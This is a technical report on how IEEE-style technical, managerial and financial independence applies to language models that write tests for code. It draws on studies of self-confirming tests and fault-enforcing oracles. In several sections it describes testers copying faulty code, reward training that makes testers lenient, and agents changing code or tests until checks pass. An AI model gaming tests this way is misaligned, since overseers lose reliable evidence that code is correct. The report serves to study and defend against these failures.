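# Technical, managerial and financial independence for AI models that write tests

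## What do engineers mean by an independent tester, and what is a self-confirming test?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with those it should give. When a failure could kill people or end a mission, engineers often have someone other than the programmers do part of the testing, because people who misunderstood a task when they wrote the program are likely to misunderstand it again when they write the tests. The same problem arises with large language models, AI systems that produce text and program code. One model may write a program and then, in the same session, write the tests used to decide whether the program is good enough. This report calls the model that writes the program the coder and the model that writes the tests the tester; a single model may fill both roles. Engineering standards distinguish technical, managerial and financial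 independence between developers and those who check their work. It is less clear which of these a tester model needs, and in what form, before its tests can catch the coder's errors.

### Verification, validation and independence

Engineers group testing with analysis, inspection and review as verification and validation, or V&V. Verification checks that software conforms to its requirements. Validation checks that it solves the right problem and meets its users' needs. Florence (2012), in *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)*, a tutorial for systems engineers, links verification to the question of whether we are building the products right and validation to whether we are building the right products. If a requirement gives the force of a thruster in the wrong unit, a program that follows the requirement exactly passes verification but should fail validation.

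Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, is V&V by an organisation separate from the developers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, defines this separation in its Standard 1012. The 2004 edition names technical, managerial and financial independence as its three parameters (IEEE, 2005), and the definitions below follow its wording. The current edition, 1012-2024, replaced the 2016 edition in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). The US space agency NASA lists the same three key parameters of independence in its software handbook.

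Technical independence calls for people who took no part in developing the software and who should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the proposed system solves it. According to IEEE, a fresh viewpoint helps to find subtle errors that people too close to the solution overlook. The independent verification and validation (IV&V) team also uses or develops its own test and analysis tools. Where a separate compiler or simulator would cost too much, the team shares the developers' and runs qualification tests on it, in case an error in the tool hides an error in the software.

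IEEE's wording on that separate understanding became weaker between 1998 and 2004. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, reprint the 1998 version, under which the IV&V effort "must" form its own understanding. The 2004 text uses "should", which IEEE reserves for optional tasks, and the passage is in an annex marked as informative. A project can therefore conform to the standard without meeting this definition of independence.

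Managerial independence places responsibility for IV&V in an organisation separate from both the developers and the managers of the programme. That organisation chooses which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to work and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developers and programme management at the same time, without needing the development group's approval first. These arrangements are meant to stop developers from steering testers away from a weak component or holding back a damaging report, which would in effect let them judge their own work.

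Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the IV&V budget. Without it, a late project can divert the testers' money into fixing development problems and leave the analysis unfinished. IEEE also mentions adverse financial pressures and influences more generally. Arthur and Nance illustrate the point with an earlier author's question about whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house.

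### Five forms of IV&V

Projects combine the three kinds of independence to different degrees. IEEE describes the five most common forms and grades the independence of each as rigorous, conditional or minimal.

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation carries out IV&V and works closely with the developers | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
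| Modified | A prime integrator manages the whole project and selects the organisation that performs IV&V, which reports to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation works side by side with the developers and reviews their interim products | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer uses its own staff, preferably people not directly involved in the development | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
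| Embedded | The developer's staff work alongside the developers and check mainly that they follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical form where an error could cause loss of life, loss of a mission or great social or financial loss. The integrated form gives up some independence for faster feedback, and the internal form does so for staff who already know the system. IEEE warns that internal IV&V testers may miss an error because of the same assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers. This warning applies most directly to a model that tests its own code.

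The grades involve some judgement. The US National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) reports a committee's study of how NASA produced the Shuttle's flight software. Its definitions are nearly the same as IEEE's, but it is stricter on technical independence because it requires the IV&V team always to reach its understanding without influence from the development team. It lists four forms and does not include the integrated one, which IEEE first defined in 2004. The committee also thought less of the modified form than IEEE does. IEEE grades that form's technical and financial independence as rigorous because the staff are separate and the budget is set aside. The committee concluded that its technical and managerial independence were incomplete because the IV&V team takes both its direction and its funding from the same organisation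 as the developers.

NASA used a mix of forms of IV&V. Two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, performed modified IV&V and reported to NASA at the same level as the development contractors. Each development contractor, including IBM, also ran an internal team under separate management. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent and examined other parts only after the Shuttle programme had identified them as a pressing issue, so the programme partly chose what Intermetrics examined. A safety and quality office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and so was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme. However, some of its money for IV&V came from that programme, so the committee did not consider it financially independent.

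The Air Force told the committee that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that findings took longer to reach the developers when the IV&V team was farther from day-to-day work.

Arthur and Nance cite a comparison of two development projects that both used V&V, but only one had it done independently. With independent V&V, errors were found a full phase earlier in development and took half the effort to remove. This is decent evidence that independence helps human teams. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of technical, managerial and financial independence, so it can't show which of them could be dropped.

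### Tests, and the models that write them

A test consists of an input and an oracle, which states the correct result for that input. Programs can generate thousands of inputs, but the oracle is harder to produce because someone or something has to know the correct result. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) calls this the oracle problem and describes it as a major bottleneck in automated testing. Testing researchers often avoid the problem by running a reference solution, a program they assume is correct, to get the expected results. Everyday development usually has no such program, because if one existed, developers would use it instead of writing a new one.

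A language model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to its input. They normally don't change while the model is in use, so two sessions with the same model run on identical weights. If those weights make the model prone to misreading a certain kind of instruction, both sessions will have that tendency.

The context is all the input a model has when it answers: the instructions, any documents or code, and the earlier conversation. The model produces its output in small pieces, each of which depends on the context and on the pieces before it. If a model writes a program and then writes the tests in the same session, the program is part of the context that the tests depend on. A new session given only the specification has the same weights but a different context.

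In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. When the model writes code, the reward often depends on whether the program passes a set of tests. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns a high reward, including behaviour that the designers of the scoring procedure did not foresee.

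### A small program and five tests

Take a shop whose specification reads: orders from 50 euros ship free, and smaller orders pay 5 euros. The coder produces this:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The program charges 5 euros for shipping on an order of exactly 50 euros, which should ship free. Whether a test finds this error depends on both its input and its oracle. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) sort tests by running each one on both the faulty program and a correct version. A test can pass or fail on each, which gives the four categories used in the right-hand column.

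| Test | On the faulty program | On a correct program | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping(50) == 0` | Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing |
| `shipping(50) == 5` | Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing |
| `shipping(50) >= 0` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `shipping(80) == 0` | Passes | Passes | Weak |
| `shipping(80) == 5` | Fails | Fails | Invalid |

A self-confirming test is one that passes a wrong program because it shares, copies or tolerates the program's error. The clearest example is `shipping(50) == 5`. Its oracle is false because it rejects correct behaviour, and it makes the same error as the program. The last test in the table also has a false oracle, but its error is unrelated to the program's, so the test fails and somebody investigates. The test `shipping(50) >= 0` is a milder case because it uses the one input that matters but accepts almost any answer.

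### Four routes to a self-confirming test

The coder and the tester may misunderstand the specification in the same way. If both take "from 50 euros" to mean "above 50 euros", the tester writes `shipping(50) == 5` without having seen the program. Among human engineers, technical independence guards against this kind of shared misreading. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, expect it when one model writes both the code and the tests, because the model probably relies on similar assumptions and reasoning each time. This is plausible, and they present it only as an argument. Their experiments compare testers that saw the code with testers that did not, but do not compare testers that share the coder's weights with testers that have other weights.

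A tester can also arrive at the same test by copying the code's behaviour. It might well have read the specification correctly on its own, but with the program in its context, it derives the expected result from what the program does. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) reports that a language model was less accurate at judging correct assertions (statements of the expected result) when the accompanying code had a bug. The model justified rejecting one correct assertion by stating that the method "is expected to return -2", which it had concluded from the implementation. Copying is not always a mistake. Older test generators such as EvoSuite deliberately record a program's current behaviour so that developers notice when a later change alters it. This is sound as long as the recorded behaviour is right.

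Training is a third route. Suppose the tester is rewarded whenever the coder's program passes. Tests with loose oracles, or with inputs on which programs seldom go wrong, then earn more reward than demanding tests, so reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. This can happen even if the tester has no intention to deceive and reads the specification correctly. The tester may be able to work out that an order of 50 euros ships free, but still write `shipping(50) >= 0` because training has made that test more likely. Giving the tester a separate context would not remove this leniency, because it comes from the incentive.

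The last way a self-confirming test can arise requires no fault in the tester. Many systems run each new test against the existing program and keep it only if it passes. They discard failing tests or send them back to the model for repair. This makes the program the standard of correctness, even though the tests are meant to check it. In our shop example, the correct test `shipping(50) == 0` fails and is discarded, while the incorrect test `shipping(50) == 5` passes and is kept.

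Charoosaei and colleagues measured what such a procedure produces. They took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas had already accepted, and deliberately put small errors into the changed code. They kept only the errors that the project's own tests missed but that some test could detect. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests for the changed lines. It saw the faulty code but never the correct version, and had up to six turns to produce a test that passed. Tests that still fail at the end are usually discarded, but the researchers kept them so they could count them.

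| Share of all tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The usual filter discards tests that fail on the current code. Its purpose is to remove invalid tests, but it also removes every fault-revealing test, because those fail on faulty code. The surviving tests are either weak or fault-enforcing. Calculating from the published counts gives a fault-enforcing share of about 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas. In one SciPy case, the planted error inverted a check for a missing optimiser. The model wrote a test that passes only if the ordinary default call raises an error, so it passes until somebody repairs the code.

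These percentages are based on planted errors, which are mechanical changes, such as a swapped comparison, used in place of real bugs. The SciPy share of fault-enforcing tests is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 8.4% to 26.2%. More important here, the tester both saw the faulty code and had to make its tests pass on it, so the effects of copying and selection cannot be separated.

### Tests that are merely incomplete

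Most tests miss most errors, which does not make them bad tests. The test `shipping(80) == 0` is correct and worth having, and the faulty program passes it only because it does not check the boundary at 50 euros. Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault when the outputs it checks differ between the faulty program and the reference solution. It detects the fault when it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference solution. An incomplete test does not trigger the fault. The test `shipping(50) == 5` triggers the fault but does not detect it, because it expects the faulty program's output and therefore passes.

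A wider range of inputs will eventually fix an incomplete set of tests. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) offers a simple guide to that range in its questions about whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, will not do what it is not supposed to do, and will respond as expected under adverse conditions. More inputs do little to fix a shared misreading, however. A tester that reads "from 50 euros" as "above 50 euros" can write a hundred tests around that boundary and still get every test of exactly 50 euros wrong.

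A tester rewarded for leniency during training can learn to avoid difficult inputs and write tests such as `shipping(80) == 0`. Inspecting that test alone would not distinguish this learned avoidance from an innocent omission. The four categories do not separate the two either, because both loose oracles and easy inputs count as weak. The difference appears only across many tests, if the gaps match the coder's usual failures more often than chance would explain.

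Once someone fixes the bug, incomplete tests still pass, but a fault-enforcing test fails, and a developer has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed their fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still passed on code with the planted error and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the rest dropped out only because developers had rewritten the code that contained the error.

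## What does each kind of independence become when the tester is a model?

IEEE wrote its definitions for organisations that employ people and hold budgets, so anyone who applies them to a tester model has to translate them. In the simplest translation, technical independence becomes separate weights, managerial independence becomes a separate training objective, and financial independence becomes a reward that does not depend on the coder's success.

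This translation fits the standard badly, though it is easy to remember. Its last two parts, objective and reward, also overlap. In reinforcement learning the objective is to earn as much reward as possible, so the reward largely defines the objective. A tester can have its own objective and still score highest when the coder's program passes. The translation also leaves out the tester's context and who controls its tests.

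### Separate weights or a fresh reading

IEEE has one rule for the people who test and another for their tools, and it isn't obvious which applies to a model. If a model counts as a person, one model cannot write both the code and the tests. If it counts as a tool, coder and tester could run on the same weights after a qualification test. IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use from that test. A popular language model has such a history, but this doesn't show whether the model misreads the same specifications when coding and when testing, so it would be a poor reason to skip the test.

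The rule about people has a clearer purpose, which is that testers should form their own understanding of the problem. A model can do this with a fresh context, without new weights. In the shop example, the coder may have settled on the reading "above 50 euros" early in its session and based everything it wrote afterwards on it. A new session given only the specification starts without that reading and, since a model's answers vary from run to run, may well arrive at the right one. A new session won't help if the weights lead to the wrong reading every time.

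A tester model from another provider, with different weights, can still adopt the coder's interpretation of the specification if it reads the coder's program and explanations. Under the standard's wording, a fresh context therefore comes closer to technical independence than different weights do. Different weights address a tendency that two sessions of the same model would share.

*Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system that relies on this kind of separation. One agent (a model that can use tools and work through a series of steps) writes the program from a written contract, while another writes tests from the same contract without seeing the program. The two have separate job data and queues and share no conversation history. The paper states that this "is not formal independence", because models trained on similar data may share blind spots.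 It also gives a cause unrelated to the models' weights, which is that an incomplete contract leaves both agents with the same gap.

### Choosing the tests and reporting the results

Managerial independence depends on who chooses the tests and who receives the findings, and giving the tester a separate training objective doesn't determine either. Suppose a tester that was rewarded in training for breaking programs writes the test `shipping(50) == 0`. If the coder's session runs the test and deletes it when it fails, the tester's objective has made no difference.

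According to the IEEE standard, when testers belong to the developer's own organisation, peer pressure may affect how aggressively they analyse the software. A training objective can also make a tester more or less aggressive. But IEEE lists several other ways to lose managerial independence, and fixing this one would leave the others.

A model that writes tests can have a fresh context but very little managerial independence. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, can pass tasks to subagents, which are separate sessions with their own instructions. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each one works in its own context and returns only a summary to the main conversation. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion when unbiased analysis matters, and gives a test writer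 as an example of a subagent worth defining. The main session then delegates to it automatically whenever a task matches its description. If the main session also writes the code, the coder decides when testing happens and receives the findings first.

*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an automotive coding assistant whose designers let developers call the verification tool themselves, because a model that produced a piece of code is poorly placed to judge it. According to the paper, this preserves the independence of safety-critical review, in which a different party controls the check. The developer is a different party from the model, but IEEE requires an organisation separate from development, and a developer who decides when to check the assistant's code is still part of development.

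### Compute as the tester's budget

Financial independence is where the simple translation differs most from the IEEE standard. IEEE is mainly concerned with who controls the budget, although it also mentions adverse influences, and a reward that rises with the coder's success can be read as one of these. Yet IEEE accepts some coupling. In the integrated form of IV&V, the successes of the two organisations are "closely coupled" so that they cooperate, and IEEE still grades the form's financial independence as rigorous because the developers do not control the money.

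For a model, the closest equivalent of that money is computation. Someone decides how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the tester may use, how long it may run, how many tests it may execute and how capable the model is. A tester with a neutral reward but too few tokens might check orders of 20 and 80 euros and stop before checking one of 50. The National Research Council's Shuttle committee described a similar problem for human testers in its chapter *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. It wrote that the scope of IV&V should depend on what the product needs but often depends on the available funds, and that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce it when they ought to expand it.

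Anthropic suggests controlling costs by routing subagents' tasks to faster, cheaper models. This can make sense for testing too, but whoever chooses the model controls part of the tester's budget. If the coder's session can choose the tester's model, or can spend a shared budget before testing starts, the tester lacks financial independence in almost exactly IEEE's sense.

A reward can also limit how much computation the tester uses. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests using a method called CURE. For a version that reasons at length before answering, they changed the tester's reward so that, among good tests, those with shorter answers scored higher. The answers became shorter during training. Shorter reasoning need not produce weaker tests, but the example shows why separating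 the tester's reward from the coder's success doesn't guarantee that the tester uses enough computation. Reward and budget both belong under financial independence, but they need separate checks.

### Sion and April's translation

Sion and April (2026) define the three kinds of independence differently in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. Technical independence means that the tester does not share the coder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may also use a different model. Managerial independence means that the coder's orchestration loop, the program that keeps the coder working until its checks pass, must not invoke, configure or terminate the tester. They replace financial independence with "incentive independence", which means that the tester's objective must not be tied to the coder's success. They argue that a tester rewarded when every check passes has the same incentive as the coder.

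This is a clear improvement. It puts context into technical independence, where the standard's wording suggests it should be, and makes managerial independence a matter of control. But because using a different model is optional, a tester with the coder's weights can fully meet the technical condition, and the term "technical independence" no longer indicates whether the weights differ. The managerial condition covers who starts, sets up and stops the tester but not who receives its findings. Budget is missing too. The ban on configuring the tester would presumably stop the coder's loop from setting a low token limit, but it would not stop a manager from moving the tester's computing time to a coder that is running late, the kind of diversion IEEE had in mind.

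The wider framework fills some of these gaps. Before any program exists, a person approves what Sion and April call a Verification Contract. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that a test could refute and the evidence needed to support them. For example, a requirement that users can read only their own documents becomes a claim that no request by one user returns another user's document, directly or through a search or export.

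The tester then works in two phases. It first writes tests from the specification, the contract and the program's public interface. Once these tests are frozen, it gets read-only access to the code and may add tests but not change the earlier ones. When a test fails, the coder receives the input, the observed behaviour and the violated claim, but never the test itself, so that the coder cannot fit the program to the tests. The tester does not repair the program. Sion and April argue that a tester that makes repairs becomes a second coder and takes on the coder's incentives. At the end, a person reads a report on which claims the tests verified, which they found violated and which nobody verified, and decides whether to release the software.

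The contract sets techniques and thresholds in advance, so the person who approves it makes some of the choices that IEEE's scheme leaves to the testers. This approach is mostly a proposal so far. In their experiment, Sion and April gave the testers the specification directly and produced no contracts or reports.

### Measuring independence between two models

Ghanem, a computer scientist at Keele University, thinks that translating the three kinds is not enough. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), he points out that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same model, so they would meet the standard but share the model's blind spots. He therefore treats independence as a property of a pair (here, a coder and a tester) that has to be measured.

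His measure starts from two probabilities for each task *x*. The first, *b(x)*, is the chance that the coder makes an error of a given kind. The second, *t(x)*, is the chance that the tester misses that error when it is present. If the two are independent once the task is fixed, the share of programs that are wrong and still pass is the average of *b(x)t(x)* over all tasks. That average can be split into two parts:

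escape rate = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the coder tends to make errors on the tasks where the tester tends to miss them. In an invented example, half the specifications are plain, and on these the coder makes an error 10% of the time and the tester misses 20% of errors. The other half are ambiguous, and on these the coder makes an error 50% of the time and the tester misses 60% of errors. The two rates average 30% and 40%, and multiplying those averages gives an estimate that 12% of programs are wrong and pass. The actual figure is 16%, the average of 2% for plain specifications and 30% for ambiguous ones.

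Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual to the expected rate the coincident-failure ratio, written ρ. In this example, ρ is 16/12, or about 1.33. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a higher value indicates correlated failure. He proposes estimating ρ with a collection of tasks containing known errors, some made by the coder and some seeded independently of the coder. ρ is then the tester's miss rate on the coder's own errors divided by its miss rate on the seeded ones. He wants ρ reported separately for each type of error, with confidence intervals, and measured again whenever either model changes.

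Ghanem also lists six things that two roles may share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, tools and context, method of verification, and the oracle's basis for deciding what is correct. Using a different vendor changes the training procedure and part of the lineage, but the training data usually still overlap. He predicts that measured overlap in data, lineage and training will be a better guide to ρ than vendor names, but he reports no experiment.

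Measuring the pair is a good idea, but ρ is easy to over-interpret. In the invented example, the coder and tester share no weights, and the ratio exceeds 1 only because ambiguous specifications are hard for both. Ghanem's first hypothesis is that a coder and a learned tester with the same origins will have a ratio above 1. A ratio of 1 would count against this, but a higher ratio would not show that the common origin caused it. To show that, we would have to compare two testers of similar ability, one with the coder's weights and one without, against the same coder and the same errors. Ghanem's protocol varies the pairings, so it could include this comparison.

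The ratio can also look good when the tester is useless. If a tied reward has taught a tester to write only tests like `shipping(50) >= 0`, it will miss nearly all of the coder's errors and the seeded ones, and ρ will be close to 1. The ratio may not reveal copying either, because a tester that copies results from whatever code it sees will also copy seeded faults. So ρ is mainly useful for finding shared misreadings, and only alongside the tester's plain miss rate.

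### Six ways to pair a coder with a tester

Most practical arrangements resemble one of six setups. CURE, for example, trains one model in both roles. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is an example of two copies trained apart. It starts a coder and a tester from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights), then rewards the coder for passing tests and the tester mainly for writing valid tests that the coder's programs fail.

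In the table, "objective" means the task the tester was trained to do, "reward" means how the tester's score relates to the coder's success, and "control" means who decides which tests count.

| Setup | Weights | Context | Objective | Reward | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | Same | Shared | General training, same as the coder's | Set earlier by the provider, often unknown | Usually the coder |
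| Same model in a fresh context | Same | Separate | General training, same as the coder's | Set earlier by the provider, often unknown | The coder's session or an outside party |
| One model trained in both roles (CURE) | Same | Separate; tester sees only the task | One for each role | Separate score for each role, but both change the same weights | Training procedure, using supplied tests |
| Two copies of one checkpoint trained apart (Code-A1) | Same at first, then different | Separate, but tester sees the program | Separate | Opposed, with credit for valid tests | Training procedure, using a reference solution |
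| Model from another provider | Different | Separate if it starts fresh | Separate, details often unknown | Set earlier by another provider, often unknown | The coder's session or an outside party |
| Fixed human-written suite | None | None; people wrote it earlier | None | None | Whoever chose the suite and can edit it |

Several entries depend on details that aren't clear from the setup's name. A model from another provider has no managerial independence if the coder's session calls it and throws away its failing tests. The same model as the coder, run in a fresh context, has considerable managerial independence if an outside program runs it and sends the results straight to a person. No setup guarantees the tester a sufficient budget.

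The two copies in Code-A1 are also less separate than the word "different" suggests. They trained jointly for 111 steps, after much longer training that they had in common, so in Ghanem's terms they still share most of their data and lineage. Their rewards, however, clearly differ in direction. In CURE, by contrast, Wang, Yang and colleagues reward the coder only for passing supplied tests, so the coder gains nothing during training when the same model, as tester, writes easy tests.

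A fixed test suite written before the program cannot contain errors copied from it, and no reward can make the suite more lenient. However, its coverage is limited. Wang, Yan and colleagues note that even carefully prepared benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question, and a fixed suite does not become harder as the coder improves.

### When a kind of independence is necessary

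To learn which safeguards we could drop, we can remove them one at a time. A kind of independence is necessary against a route to self-confirming tests if removing only that kind reopens the route. Suppose a tester has different weights from the coder, a fresh context, a neutral reward and enough tokens, and an outside party decides which tests count. Suppose we then show it the coder's program and change nothing else. If it starts to expect a charge of 5 euros on an order of exactly 50 because the program charges it, then withholding the program was necessary against copying. We could instead give the tester the coder's weights and count the misreadings they share, or let the coder delete failing tests and count how many correct ones it deletes.

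The answer will usually be a matter of degree. After the change, a route may produce a few more self-confirming tests or many more, and a small increase may not justify the cost of a second model. The answer also applies only to that route. Different weights might be necessary to prevent shared misreadings but do nothing about a coder that deletes tests.

It is difficult to change only the tester's weights. Switching to another provider's model also changes the training and probably the ability. It can change the effort too. In Sion and April's experiment, the tester with the coder's weights used a median of about 126,000 tokens per run, while the other provider's model used about 70,000 with the same output limit. A difference in the errors they find could come from the weights, training, ability or effort.

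Two safeguards may also block the same route, so that removing only one has no effect. In Code-A1, the tester sees the program and could copy a wrong result from it, but the training procedure runs each test's input on a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected result. Hiding the program is therefore unnecessary for preventing wrong expected results in Code-A1. It might become necessary without the reference solution, so the experiment has to remove both safeguards to show that neither mattered.

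## Should the tester see the code it tests?

Most tools that write tests with language models show the model the program. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that 75% of the model-based approaches to writing oracles put the program in the prompt, while only 30% include a specification. Showing the program is practical because a test has to call functions by the right names and with the right arguments, and the program is the easiest place to find them. But the tester can also copy from the program. Withholding it would be an easy safeguard, if it worked, because it requires no second model or retraining.

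### How code becomes an expected result

Copying the program's behavior takes less interpretation than reading the specification. To complete `shipping(50) ==` from the specification, the tester has to decide what "orders from 50 euros" means. If it can see the program, it only has to predict that the function returns 5 and write 5 as the expected result.

Training probably encourages this shortcut. Test files in public code bases mostly pass on the code they accompany, so a model trained on them learns to write tests that agree with the code. This is conjecture, but it fits the results of *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, which studied four models on 24 Java repositories and found that their oracles were more likely to match what the code did than what its developers intended. Performance was up to 15.4% higher when tests used developers' naming conventions instead of EvoSuite's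 automatic ones. A test name like `free_shipping_from_50` shows what the developer intended even when the code is wrong.

### Faulty programs, with and without the code in view

Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much worse a tester performs when it sees faulty code. They used five models (named in the table below) and three collections of Python tasks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. Each task comes with a description, a reference solution and a set of tests. The models wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers kept only programs that gave a wrong output on at least one of the supplied tests. They dropped programs that crashed or failed more than half of the tests, then kept the program that failed the fewest for each task. The faults are therefore real model errors that are fairly hard to find.

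The models then wrote tests in new sessions from the description alone, the code alone, or both. A repair loop fixed only compilation errors. The experiment kept tests that failed on the faulty program, so it can separate copying from selection, unlike Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment.

Testers that had only the description detected about 25% of the faults, while testers that wrote their tests after the faulty code detected about 14%, over two fifths fewer. The paper gives such differences with a plain percent sign, as in "11.7% more faults", but they must be percentage points, because going from 14% to 25% is a gain of 11 points but a relative gain of nearly 80%.

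The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each arrangement lost compared with testing from the description alone.

| Model | Description and code, new session | Summary of the code first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation as the coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
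| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

The bottom row averages the figures above it. The paper's own averages are a point lower for chain-of-thought (13.4) and for the same conversation (11.7), which doesn't affect the conclusion. Every loss in the table is statistically significant.

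Testers that had both the description and the code did only 1.9 points better than testers that had the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model. So the testers that had both made little use of the description, even though it was the correct specification.

Prompting the model to reason more did not help either. With chain-of-thought, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes tests, and with chain-of-verification, it checks its finished tests and corrects them. In both cases the faulty code stays in the context, so the model can arrive at the program's answer again. Summarising the code first did slightly worse, which isn't surprising, since an accurate summary of a faulty program includes the fault.

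For the last column, the researchers simulated an ordinary session with a coding assistant. They gave the model the task, inserted the faulty program as its reply and then asked for tests. A new session with only the description lacks both the conversation and the code, so comparing the two sessions doesn't show which one matters. The column for a new session with description and code helps to separate their effects. Its average loss of 13.2 points is close to the 12.7 points lost in the coder's conversation, so starting a new session did not help if the tester then read the program. A real session might cause a larger loss than this simulated one, because it would also contain the coder's reasoning and explanations.

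### Good inputs with wrong answers

The better testers did not write more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, and the smaller set detected more faults. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer tests from the description than in any other arrangement.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't explain the gap either. It ranged from 95.7% to 99.2% across the models when they worked from the description, and from 95.2% to 98.8% when they worked in the coder's conversation. Coverage doesn't measure whether the oracle is right, since `shipping(50) == 0` and `shipping(50) == 5` run the same lines. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that a test with a wrong expectation passes on the faulty code and covers it, so judging generated tests by passes and coverage rewards this kind of test.

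The best clue is that tests written from the description detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. The testers that saw the code were at least as good at finding inputs that make the faulty program go wrong, but they lost their advantage when they had to state the right answer. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem lies in the oracles, the part of a test that defines the correct result.

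They did not check the oracles directly, though. A test that triggers a fault without detecting it may expect the faulty output, have a loose oracle like `shipping(50) >= 0`, or expect a third value that neither program returns. Only a test that expects the faulty output shows copying. Copying is still the most likely explanation, because adding the code to the prompt was enough to produce the gap.

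### Vague descriptions

Real specifications are often less clear than these task descriptions, so Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three weakened versions of each description. One left out information, one used vaguer words and one changed the syntax and formatting. Tests written from these versions still detected 14.0, 11.6 and 10.6 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code. Some models did better with a weakened description than with the original.

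The paper goes too far in concluding that testing from the description works better regardless of the description's quality. MBPP consists of introductory problems that have been public for years, so a model can often guess what the function should do, or may remember it, even if the description is poor. But it can't guess a particular shop's threshold for free shipping, so the description has to state it.

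A more serious limit is that the experiment included only faulty programs. It therefore didn't measure how often tests written from a description reject correct programs, and a tester that rejects everything is useless. The five models were also small or fairly old by late 2026, and even the better arrangement missed about three quarters of the faults, which were deliberately difficult.

### Results from real projects

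Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested stronger models on larger programs. Their benchmark takes changes that developers made to 140 open-source Python projects and turns them into requests for a coding agent. It uses the developers' own tests, which the agent never sees, to check whether the agent fulfilled each request.

Ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, made about 55,000 submissions and ran some tests before 97% of them. Of the submissions whose last checks had passed, 8.3% were wrong, compared with 8.6% of all submissions and about 9% of those without a passing run (calculated from the published shares). A passing run in the coder's own session was therefore almost useless as a sign of correct code. Copying is only one possible reason. Others are that many of these runs used the project's existing tests, which often don't cover the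 new request, and that an agent can keep changing its code or tests until the tests pass.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried testing from the specification alone. Four models each wrote eight test suites for one request per project without seeing any program. The researchers ran the suites on the developers' correct program. If a model had earlier got the same request wrong, they also ran its suites on its wrong programs.

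| Model | Suites passing the correct human program | Suites failing the model's own wrong programs (95% interval) | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1.0–28.9) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (42.5–92.7) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23.3–78.3) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67.0–97.5) | 20 |

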